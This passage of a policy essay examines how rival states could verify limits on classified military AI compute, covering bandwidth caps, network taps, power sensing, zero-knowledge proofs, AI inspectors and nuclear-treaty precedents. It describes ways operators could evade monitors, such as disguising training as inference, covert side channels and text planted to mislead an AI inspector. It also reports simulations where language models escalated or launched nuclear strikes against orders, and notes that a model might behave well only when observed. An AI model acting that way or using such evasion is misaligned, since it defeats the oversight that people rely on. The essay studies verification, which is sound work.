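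A capped pool of exempt military chips is a reasonable compromise for a ceiling on training compute, but a poor one for a limit on using AI to automate AI research. Under the earlier assumptions, 3,000 chips could run 6,000 fast AI researchers at once, and these could write code and design experiments without training any models.

### Switching commercial chips to secret work

A cap on secret chips would mean little if a government could quickly take over commercial ones. Carroll (2026), a Space Force officer, argues in an opinion piece for The Hill, *The US military needs a commercial backup plan*, that the United States should prepare to do that. Carroll worries that the military could run short of classified chips in a war, when it might need thousands of them to retrain its models as conditions changed.

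Carroll says the dedicated facilities that now handle classified work are typically on military bases and staffed only by American citizens. Under the proposal, the military could temporarily use commercial data centres in emergencies it had defined in advance. Software would control who could see the data and make sure nothing sensitive remained afterwards. Carroll compares this to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which lets the military call on commercial aircraft without owning them. Retraining an important model might then take days instead of weeks.

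Carroll argues for military readiness and doesn't discuss arms control, but the plan would alarm a rival relying on a training ceiling. A commercial site with 100,000 of the chips assumed earlier could reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A site the size of Colossus 2, with nearly 1.2 million chips, could in theory do it in less than three days. If monitoring stopped whenever the work became classified, a state could finish a forbidden run before its rival had decided how to respond.

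The plan could also make a capped pool easier to accept. Carroll advises the government not to stockpile chips in classified data centres, where they would sit idle between crises. A military that could borrow commercial chips in an emergency would have less reason to demand a large permanent pool.

An agreement could allow such borrowing under rules like those in paragraph 14. The state would give notice before classified work began, report how many chips it was using and say when they would return. Unlike the IAEA's inspectors, the rival would need at least enough monitoring to continue during that time to rule out a large training run. A government at war would be reluctant to announce that it had just mobilised 100,000 chips, but its rival would probably assume something worse if the monitors at a site that large suddenly stopped reporting.

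## How could a classified cluster be checked without exposing its work?

A rival state could confirm that a classified cluster's hardware cannot train a large model, or it could test evidence of what the chips have run. Limiting the hardware would expose far fewer secrets and could be ready sooner, but it restricts what the cluster can do. Testing the evidence would let the military do any permitted work, but in most designs a computer that the rival trusts would have to read some of that work.

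### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues set four subgoals for verification. Satellites, chip records and spies can help most with one of them, finding hidden clusters. The other three concern what the known clusters do and whether it follows the rules, and they mostly need evidence from inside those clusters. A state could cheat by defeating any one of the four checks, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest check.

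Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each is a separate way of pursuing all four subgoals, so if one layer fails, another may still catch a violation.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in July 2025, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Secure chips | AI chips keep signed records of their own work | Some features exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
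| Network taps | Separate devices record the data moving between chips | Analysis methods are unfinished, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use and other signals, while trusted computers re-run some of the declared work | Methods are unfinished, and the computers for the analysis don't exist yet |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Ready to set up, with unclear effectiveness |
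| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple and well established, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Spies and hackers collect evidence | Well established, with unclear effectiveness |

The layers closest to ready all depend on people, and would probably work worst at a classified site. A commercial project has many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A military could use a small group that its security officers vetted and kept watching, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs. Inspectors and their hosts could agree on a narrow list of interview questions, but an officer who said too much might be committing a crime, so a witness's nervousness or silence would prove little.

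A classified site would therefore have to rely more heavily on technical checks, which are the less mature half of the table.

### Small groups of chips on slow connections

The least intrusive technical check is the restriction suggested for a capped pool, which is to make the connections between chips too slow for the constant exchange of updates that large-scale training needs. Scher and Thiergart would do this as follows:

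1. The operator arranges its chips in groups of about 128. Inside a group, the chips keep their ordinary fast links, which can carry more than 400 gigabits a second.
2. Each group gets a connection to everything else that carries only about 1 megabit a second.
3. Inspectors check the cables and networking equipment, then use cameras and random visits to confirm that nobody has changed them.
4. A physical switch allows a fast connection for short periods, perhaps every 48 hours, so that the operator can load a new model. Over the slow connection, loading the model in their example would take about 75 days.

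That model is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on groups of 128 H100s. A group sending its updates in full would have to move about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. The same group answering questions would need about 85 kilobytes a second at most, roughly 1.5 million times less. Researchers keep finding ways to train over slower connections, so Scher and Thiergart assumed that the updates could shrink by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 megabytes a second. Their limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second is still about 100 times too slow.

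One group could train a small model by itself. With the chips assumed earlier, it would perform

128 × (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 4 × 10^23 operations

in 90 days. That is 0.4% of a 10^26 run, and at the same pace the full run would take about 62 years. Better algorithms would erode this margin. If they improved sixfold a year, then after three years one group could match the best model the ceiling first allowed in about 105 days. The groups would have to shrink over time, which would eventually make it hard to run large models on them at all.

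A model could still be sent out over the slow connection. One with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, is 5.6 × 10^11 bits and would take about six and a half days to send at 1 megabit a second. The limit restricts training because training requires the groups to exchange updates repeatedly. The fast setting on the switch is an obvious way to cheat, so inspectors would need to control how long it was on and how much data passed through.

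An operator might also add a hidden connection. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the physical routes it could take, including radio, sound, power cables and cooling water. MIRI proposes metal enclosures, devices that drown out signals with noise, sensors that detect them, and unannounced inspections. It aims to limit any leak to a few kilobits a second, which is much cheaper than stopping it completely. At 5 kilobits a second, sending the same 70-billion-parameter model would take over three years.

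MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the cluster. This is an informed guess, based on three weeks of reading other people's research, about a system that nobody has tested. Classified sites may already have some of the necessary shielding, since governments shield secure rooms to keep signals from escaping. But that shielding is designed to protect the occupants from outsiders, so a rival that distrusts the occupants would want to test it with its own instruments.

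Scher and Thiergart give bandwidth limits a high chance of working, with less than two years of development. The limits suit secret work mainly because inspectors need to see cables and switches but no code, data or weights. The military would lose some uses, because images and video could exceed the limit. As with a capped pool, the groups could still produce training data for a cluster elsewhere. A state that left the agreement could also reconnect its chips quickly, giving a rival little warning.

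### Recording traffic without reading it

A military that wanted to train models on its cluster would need some way to prove what it had run. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Naci Cankaya and colleagues designed a device for recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, builds a complete inspection system around such devices. It would work roughly like this:

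1. The operator cuts the cluster off from the outside world except for a few optical cables, each with a device called a network tap.
2. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that would be different if anyone changed the traffic. The hash serves as a cryptographic commitment.
3. Only the hashes go to the checking state. The inspected state receives an identical copy of the outgoing signal, recalculates the hashes and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
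4. The inspected state stores the original traffic.
5. Later, the checking state picks some hashes at random. The inspected state feeds the matching originals into a sealed evaluation room inside its own facility.
6. At least three computers in the room examine them separately. One is trusted by the inspected state, one by the checking state and one by a third party. Each confirms that the originals match the hashes, re-runs the work and applies the agreed rules.
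7. If the computers agree, one short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two states investigate.

In this design, each state checks the other's equipment by examining a copy of what it sends. A simple optical splitter makes the copy. The splitter can be two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The design therefore doesn't need a processor that both states trust. Cankaya thinks such a processor is close to impossible, since arms-control researchers have tried for three decades and managed only very simple ones.

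A hash can't be turned back into the original message, but a rival could guess a short message, calculate its hash and see whether it matches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could find any plausible sequence of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. Military messages full of standard phrases might be easier still to guess. A simple remedy is to calculate each hash from a longer stretch of traffic, such as 100 packets.

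The device has been designed but not built. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built some of the components that run at full speed, and the team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration within months. Storage looks affordable. Under pessimistic assumptions, a cluster with 100,000 chips would produce 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, which would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million.

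The AI's own answers are harder to check because computers that re-run a model may get slightly different results from rounding. The checkers would have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues put the worst-case leak at 40 megabits a second for a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. That assumes every chip is generating text at full speed and the operator controls all the answers.

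Exact reproduction would close most of this gap. Cankaya argues that it is already practical for inference if the operator records details such as how many requests the chips processed together. One critic who commented on the draft agreed but thought it would be much harder for training. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready. Under a ceiling on training compute, this would leave out training itself, the activity the states most want to check. A tap at the edge of the cluster also records only what goes in and out, so it can't rule out hidden work whose results stay inside.

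Cankaya also appears to have written MIRI's survey of hidden connections. The three pieces fit together well, but they are largely one researcher's view of what would work, and the draft includes a request for security experts to find mistakes in it.

### How many records inspectors must open

The checking state would need to open surprisingly few records. If a fraction f of them break the rules and inspectors open n at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

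1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of records broke the rules and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1% broke the rules, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same confidence. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks would be enough at the 1% rate whether a cluster produced a million records or a billion. A state that cheated at that rate for two days, with 300 checks each day, would have about a 0.2% chance of escaping detection on both days.

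Random checks are good at catching constant cheating but can easily miss a single violation. If an operator moved a forbidden model out of a cluster and the transfer appeared in only one of a billion records, 300 random checks would have about a one in three million chance of finding it. Inspectors could greatly improve their chances by sampling records in proportion to their size, because a model is a very large file.

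A military would probably ask for the right to withhold a few of its most sensitive records, which would greatly weaken the check. Suppose it could refuse three of the 300 and still pass. A cheating state would use its refusals on the records that would expose it, so inspectors would catch it only if they picked at least four such records. With f = 1%, the chance of that is about 35%. Inspectors could compensate by opening more records, but the military would then be exposing more of its work in order to withhold a few records.

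### Measuring power and re-running work

Inspectors would also want to know whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that the chips did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for cloud companies to apply to each customer:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. A cloud company can work it out from usage records, but an intelligence agency would be reluctant to give those to a rival. Utilisation is therefore harder to establish than the other three numbers, and a small error in it has a large effect. For 3,000 of the chips assumed earlier, running for 90 days, the difference between 40% and 50% utilisation is about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. That is more than twice what MIRI's draft treaty would allow for an entire new model.

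Power meters could reduce the uncertainty, since chips draw more electricity when they work harder, and training and inference tend to produce different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and other work, including training hidden within declared inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the regular rhythm of training in a whole data centre's power draw, and estimates what an operator would have to give up to hide from it. All of that study's power data came from a mathematical model. Power sensing is therefore still at the stage of laboratory measurements and simulations, and a real site with a determined operator would be a much harder test.

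Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements alone would stop a government from disguising training as inference. In their example, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. An operator could slow its training to look like inference. The run would take twice as long, but a state that badly wanted the model might accept the delay.

Their suggested improvement suits secret work unusually well. Inspectors would briefly see the code while the cluster ran a permitted model on harmless data, and would record the pattern of power use and network traffic. The military could then run the model on classified data while inspectors checked only that the pattern stayed the same. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce much the same pattern whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity. But every new kind of work would need another visit, and nobody has shown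 that the patterns are distinctive enough to stop a state from faking them.

Re-running declared work gives stronger evidence. A secure computer repeats randomly chosen segments of a training run and compares the results with the operator's records. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to invent convincing records for training that never took place, and they list better tests for fake records as an open research problem. The secure computer would also need the weights and the training data, so it raises the same difficulty as the sealed room.

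Inspectors could clear the chips' memory without access to secret data. The military would remove its files, and inspectors would fill the memory with random numbers and demand some of them back at unpredictable moments. If the chips returned the right numbers fast enough, the memory would have no room left for a half-trained model. Cankaya's draft estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of chips and hours for its drives. Researchers have tried related methods on small devices, but work on AI clusters is just beginning. An agency that needed its models around the clock would need spare chips to cover the interruption.

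### Secure chips and zero-knowledge proofs

In principle, the AI chips could produce the evidence. A feature called secure boot makes a chip start only with approved software, and that software could sign a record of every model the chip trained or ran. Confidential computing, a related feature, lets two parties combine secret data in a program they have both approved, without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software.

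That pilot involved cooperative partners, but Baker and colleagues expect today's chips to fail against a hostile government. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's secure computing features. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws in finished chips, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Better engineering may not solve the political problem, which is that Beijing would have to trust chips designed by an American company to report accurately on the American military.

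Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to trust the chip. They show mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data in it. An agency could prove that a declared model produced a particular answer without the rival learning the question or the weights. This is the best fit for a classified cluster, since no foreign computer would handle the secret data.

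The technique is still slow. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. The chip assumed earlier could process that many tokens in well under a second. But with random sampling, the agency would have to prove very little of its work. Cankaya calculates that 100 A100s could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the rival could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests on a cluster of 200,000 chips had broken the rules.

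Those figures are for a small model. Cankaya estimates that proofs for a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as long, which is still practical. The bigger problems are that most existing systems reveal the model's general design and don't reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips. For now, Cankaya prefers the sealed room, but would replace it with zero-knowledge proofs if they mature.

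### AI inspectors

A person or a program must still decide whether the work in an opened record was allowed. A program can easily check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a long series of experiments amounts to forbidden AI research takes judgement. A human inspector could make that judgement, but would leave knowing what was in the records.

Hendrycks and colleagues would avoid this by using AI inspectors, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". Baker and colleagues add that an AI inspector can choose new tests in response to what it finds, as a human inspector would, and that its hosts can wipe its memory afterwards.

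Cankaya describes an AI inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Claude. It uses measurements such as power, temperature and memory use to judge whether a cluster is training or running a model and to estimate the model's size. Another system, Agentic Witnessing, reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Both are demonstrations that haven't been tested against a government trying to fool them. For example, an operator could plant text in its records to mislead an AI inspector, and the rival couldn't detect this from a one-word answer.

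The two states would also have to agree on whose AI to use, since neither would want to rely on its rival's model. They could each bring one and release a verdict only when both models agreed, but they would then need a way to settle disagreements without showing anyone the evidence.

### A rival's equipment and inspectors inside a secret site

A commercial data centre might tolerate all this as an expensive nuisance, but a military would first object to the foreign equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both states examine the designs, scan the finished devices, take some apart and keep them off the internet. These precautions could be enough for a tap that only calculates hashes, because the inspected state would have a copy of the signal and the tap's owner would struggle to send anything else unnoticed.

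The sealed room is harder to accept because the rival's computer inside it reads the military's records. A leak of a few kilobits a second from the main cluster is too slow to be much use to a cheating operator, but an informant's name takes up only a few dozen bytes, and Cankaya concedes that even a leak of a few bits from the sealed room could matter. The proposed answer is to keep the room tiny, possibly three racks of equipment, and guard it with extreme care. A government might agree to this for an unclassified cluster that trains models, but the National Security Agency seems very unlikely to feed intercepted messages into a room with a Chinese computer in it, however well guarded the room is.

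Inspectors raise a similar problem, because American classified data centres are typically staffed only by American citizens. An inspector checking cables and switches could be escorted, with the screens off, and would learn little besides the number and arrangement of the chips, but one who examined code would learn much more. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who examine code might have to live on site, with limits on their contact with home, and note that AI secrets may be out of date within months or a couple of years. That may be true of a training method, but revealing an informant's identity can be dangerous even decades later.

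The monitoring equipment could also reveal the bursts of activity that accompany an operation. Taps produce more hashes when traffic increases, and power meters show when the chips are under heavy load. The operator could send dummy traffic to keep the flow constant, or the site could store its measurements and release only a total after a delay.

The longest delay the rival could accept would depend on the size of the cluster. The 3,000-chip pool described earlier would need years to reach 10^26 operations, so a report every three months would leave plenty of time to respond. A site with 100,000 chips could reach that total in about a month, so the rival would want a report at least every week or two. Small secret clusters are therefore much easier to reconcile with verification than large ones.

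### False alarms and disputed faults

Suppose inspectors open 300 records a day and their software flags one innocent record in 1,000. They would get about 110 false alarms a year. A state that broke the rules in 0.1% of its records would only double that number, and it could blame each alarm on a software error. Critics of Cankaya's draft made much the same objection. The argument that a cheating state can't risk being caught even once holds only if alarms reliably indicate cheating.

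Ordinary hardware faults also make the results of checks harder to interpret. Based on Meta's experience of training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. A hash might fail to match because somebody replaced a record or because of a memory error. Either side might also cause a fault deliberately to send a small amount of information out of the site. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the states agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate, but leave the investigation itself for later.

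Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm in stages. The checking state could ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific problem, demand more intrusive checks, ask the operator to pause the cluster and finally impose partial penalties. At a commercial site, an innocent company could usually resolve the concern by showing inspectors more. A military might refuse at the second stage to protect its secrets, and its rival would not learn what caused the alarm.

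Disputes over bandwidth limits should be easier to settle. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors can re-inspect the cables, and the military can allow this without opening any files. The inspectors might not be able to tell what happened while the camera was off, but they would know how many chips were in the group and how long the gap lasted, so they could calculate the most anyone could have done with those chips in that time.

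## What could governments disclose and still keep their secrets?

Most of the technical checks that would suit a treaty still need research or are speculative, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Declarations need no new equipment, so a government could tell its rival next month how many chips it holds for secret work.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation rather than agreed limits. They think it may be too early for AI arms control because countries are still working out what they want from AI in national security. Declarations could start as confidence-building measures and later support a limit, but a limit would require much more certainty that the declarations were true.

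### Six disclosures, from least to most revealing

The order below is approximate, since a small change in the terms could make any of these disclosures much more or less revealing.

| Disclosure | What it could assure a rival of | What it gives away | Can the rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total chips held for classified use | An upper limit on secret computing | The scale and growth of secret AI work | Only roughly, from chip sales |
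| Site locations | That the large sites it can see are accounted for | Targets for spies and saboteurs | Yes for large declared sites, but it can't rule out others |
| Notice of large training runs | That no big new model will come as a surprise | The timing of projects | No, without monitoring equipment on site |
| Sealed register of models | That the state can't rewrite its records later | The number of models, and the details of any entry it opens | It can check the seal, but not whether an entry was true |
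| Capability results in broad bands | Roughly how dangerous the models are | Some strengths and weaknesses | No, unless its own testers take part |
| Managed visits | That the declared hardware is there | The site's layout and some of its routines | Yes, as far as the access allows |

A national total is the easiest figure to disclose. The United States had long kept the size of its nuclear stockpile secret, but in May 2010 it announced that the stockpile had contained 5,113 warheads the previous September. The announcement didn't reveal where any warhead was. Russia didn't publish its own total, and no outsider could confirm the American one.

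A total for classified chips would have the same weakness, but a rival that believed the total could calculate how long those chips would need to complete a forbidden training run. The state could count the chips of all its agencies together, so that the total didn't reveal how many the National Security Agency had. The total would have to be in a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, because otherwise the state could replace old chips with much faster ones and report the same number.

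Governments could also disclose where their AI sites are, and they have disclosed more sensitive locations before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). A rival's satellites will probably find a large cluster anyway, so declaring it adds little risk. The risk is higher for a small site or a classified hall inside a commercial building, where the declaration might be the rival's only clue. It is higher still under mutual assured AI malfunction, because a list of AI sites would also be a list of places to sabotage. A state could declare only sites above 10 megawatts, but those are the sites its rival could most easily find on its own.

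Governments could notify each other before training runs, as they have for missile tests. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile. Satellites can detect a launch, so each side would know if the other had failed to give notice. An unannounced training run would be much harder to detect.

Daley proposes that a jointly run technical body compare records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring. It would need to work quickly, because finding a forbidden training run after somebody has trained and copied the model gives no warning. Daley cautions that even a series of bare totals could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Reporting on fixed dates and giving totals only as wide ranges would reveal less.

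To create a sealed register, the state would write a record for each model, giving its base model, training total and date. It would add a secret random number to each record and to the model's weights, hash each file, and give its rival only the hashes. Without the random numbers, the rival could recognise any popular open model by hashing the public weights. If a dispute arose, the state could open one entry and the rival could confirm that nobody had changed it. The hashes would only prove that the state hadn't altered its records. The records could have been false from the start, and the state could have left a model out.

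A government could disclose capability bands, which would reveal less than exact scores. A four-band scale for hacking, for example, might run from "little help to a skilled attacker" to "can break into well-defended networks alone". The government would report the highest band that any of its classified models had reached. It might understate the band to avoid inspections, or exaggerate it to frighten its rival, as Nikita Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

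### How earlier treaties combined secrecy with inspection

Baker examined three kinds of nuclear treaty: nonproliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest verification system for each kind has had no known major failures. That record is encouraging, but it can't include undiscovered cheating, and there were few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker systems did fail. The IAEA originally concentrated on sites that countries declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

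The START treaties limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. START I took effect in 1994 and New START in 2011. Each side declared the number, type and location of its missiles and bombers, and updated the data every six months. Inspectors visited bases at short notice, up to 18 times a year under New START. At a missile base they could choose one missile, and the hosts would show them its front end with covers over the warheads, so that the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design.

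Governments could count chips much as they counted warheads under START. But START limited the number of warheads, so a correct count showed whether a missile matched its declaration. A correct count of chips would show only how much training a cluster could do.

START I also covered telemetry, the measurements, such as acceleration, that a missile sends by radio during a test flight. The treaty limited the total weight that each side's missiles could carry, and telemetry helped the other side estimate it. Both sides agreed, with some exceptions, not to encrypt these broadcasts and to exchange recordings after each flight. Each side could also record the broadcasts with its own antennas and compare them with the recordings it received. New START had no such weight limit, so it reduced the exchange to at most five flights a year, chosen by the country that launched the missiles.

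The nearest AI equivalent is a training log, which records how much computing a run has used and how well the model is learning. Developers already keep these logs, so handing one over would be easy. But a log isn't broadcast by radio, so a rival would have no recording of its own to check it against.

The START system also depended on relations between the two governments. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and, as Fujimoto and Benz note, the treaty expired in February 2026.

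The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, deals more directly with secret sites. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, including a military base. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. MIRI's draft AI treaty is much weaker here because its surprise inspections need a consensus that would include the suspected state.

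The host can't refuse a challenge inspection, but it can manage access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It may also let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of opening all of them. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

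No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a government with something to hide. The rules would also work poorly for AI. A host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the disputed area. An operator could erase a model from a cluster in that time, though removing every trace of a chemical weapon would be difficult. And if the host is allowed to switch off the computers, inspectors can't examine the most likely evidence of a forbidden training run. For a classified cluster, managed access would work best for counting chips and tracing cables.

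Warhead inspections are harder because the object that inspectors need to measure is secret. A radiation detector can help distinguish a real warhead from a fake, but detailed readings would also reveal the warhead's design. Scientists from several countries have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a sealed box containing the detector and a simple computer. The computer compares the readings with agreed limits, and a green or red light shows the result. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system in the Trilateral Initiative. The system was designed to check whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was of the type used in weapons, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. British and Norwegian scientists later built a barrier together.

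The host worried that the information barrier might leak secrets, while the inspectors worried that the host might have rigged it to show a passing result. No arms treaty has yet used such a barrier to inspect warheads.

A simpler measurement worked under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable physical measurement that could reveal harmful behaviour in advance. They are right about behaviour, but their argument applies less to a limit on training compute, because chips, cables and electricity can all be measured.

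Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. Exchanging chip totals could be a modest but reasonable start for AI too, as long as neither side mistook it for proof of compliance.

### What a state's own overseers can add

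A government that won't admit a rival's inspectors could ask people in its own country to confirm its declarations. Outside testers with security clearances could run agreed tests on the classified network. For sensitive assessments of the monitoring methods, Daley suggests a cleared or jointly trusted panel that would keep its own methods secret but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. A similar panel could report capability bands. Government evaluation bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could also do this work. If American and Chinese institutes used the same tests, "band 2" would at least mean the same thing in both countries.

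Legislators have more power than testers, because they can demand documents and withhold money, but secrecy may prevent them from telling anyone what they learn. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, then added "not wittingly". Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew the answer was wrong, but could not say so publicly because the programme was classified. The public found out three months later, when newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden. A foreign government that took the committee's silence as evidence that no such programme existed would have been wrong.

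Protected whistleblowing can catch violations that senior officials don't know about. American intelligence staff can take a classified complaint to an inspector general, who can pass it to Congress. This could work well if a contractor secretly exceeded a training limit. It is less promising if the country's leaders ordered the violation, because the complaint would stay inside the government that was cheating.

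A rival would have good reasons to discount all these overseers. The suspected state chooses them or grants their clearances, controls much of what they see, and can prosecute them for talking. They may also share its aims. An American tester who discovered that the Pentagon had secretly broken an agreement might be appalled and still not want Beijing to know.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in 1975, then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. No Soviet legislator or inspector exposed it. Western governments learned much about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989.

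Domestic oversight also reveals more in the United States than in China. American courts, reporters and members of Congress have disclosed a good deal about the Pentagon's use of Claude, and Chinese officials can read all of it. American officials can expect to learn much less from China's legislature, which rarely challenges the Communist Party's leaders. If an agreement counted each side's domestic oversight equally, the United States would be accepting weaker evidence than it provided.

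Domestic oversight can help make a government's declaration accurate. The IAEA requires countries under its full safeguards to keep their own accounts of nuclear material, which its inspectors then verify independently. A defence ministry would need something similar for AI, since it can't honestly report how many chips its agencies and contractors hold until somebody has counted them. Careful auditors would also find many innocent mistakes before a rival could take them for cheating. And a government that wanted to lie would have to deceive its own auditors or persuade them to join in, so more people could expose it.

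### Proposals for shared checks on military AI

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (June 2026) describes a proposal for countries to agree on what to share about their military AI. The proposal lists model weights, code, training data and logs, with privacy protections so that no country has to hand over everything. The article doesn't name the study behind it, but its examples and findings match those in Fujimoto and Benz's paper.

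They worry mainly about how a model will behave, which limiting its size doesn't address. They cite simulations in which language models made decisions for rival countries. All five models in one experiment escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In a later experiment with 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Those models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, so the results are a poor guide to today's systems. A rival would still want to know how a new military model behaves in a crisis, but testing may not reveal this because the model might behave well only when observed. Help Net Security compares such a model to malware that stays quiet until it reaches its target.

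Sharing weights would reveal far more than anything in the table. A rival with a military model's weights could run the model, look for weaknesses and perhaps recover some of the secret information used to train it. Sealed checks could reduce that risk, but they need the unfinished technology described in the previous section.

Help Net Security also describes a more modest system that would track only the compute each country uses for military AI development, much as inspectors now track nuclear material. This would avoid exposing commercial laboratories, but a government could evade it by doing military work in a commercial data centre and calling it civilian. Under an agreement that exempted the military, a government could instead pass off civilian work as military. Both arrangements would need a reliable way to tell military work from civilian work.

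*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) is an options paper from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. It starts with talks instead of inspections, proposing an official dialogue on military AI, a leaders' summit that includes AI, and informal meetings with more engineers and company experts. If cooperation with China proves impossible, it suggests working with allies such as Britain and Japan.

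Camp and Bachman favour talks on military AI because talks on commercial AI might threaten American companies with new rules. They also note that China submitted a position paper on regulating military AI to a United Nations weapons conference in 2021, and that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Their reasoning makes sense for choosing how to start talks. But commercial and military AI increasingly use the same models, so although negotiators could discuss rules for battlefield use without affecting the companies, a limit on training would affect them.

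The proposal for more engineers is easy to support. Camp and Bachman count at least eight informal or semi-official American-Chinese meetings on AI since 2022, and say that most participants came from foreign policy or the military. Those people can agree on principles, but someone who has run a large cluster would be quicker to notice that moving a few cables could defeat a proposed inspection. The paper recommends that Sandia's own Cooperative Monitoring Center help with much of this work. The center has an obvious interest in that recommendation, but also relevant experience.

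### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

Several of Sandia's suggestions have since become American policy. Trump and Xi discussed AI at summits in May, September and November 2026, and they expect to meet again in mid-December.

The May talks in Beijing focused on a threat to both governments. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported plans for a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting powerful models. According to The Wire China, American media also reported that autonomous weapons were on the agenda, but neither government had confirmed this. The leaders agreed to start an official dialogue on AI; the last official talks had been in May 2024. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds that gap remarkable given how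 fast AI was developing and argues that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition.

In September the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

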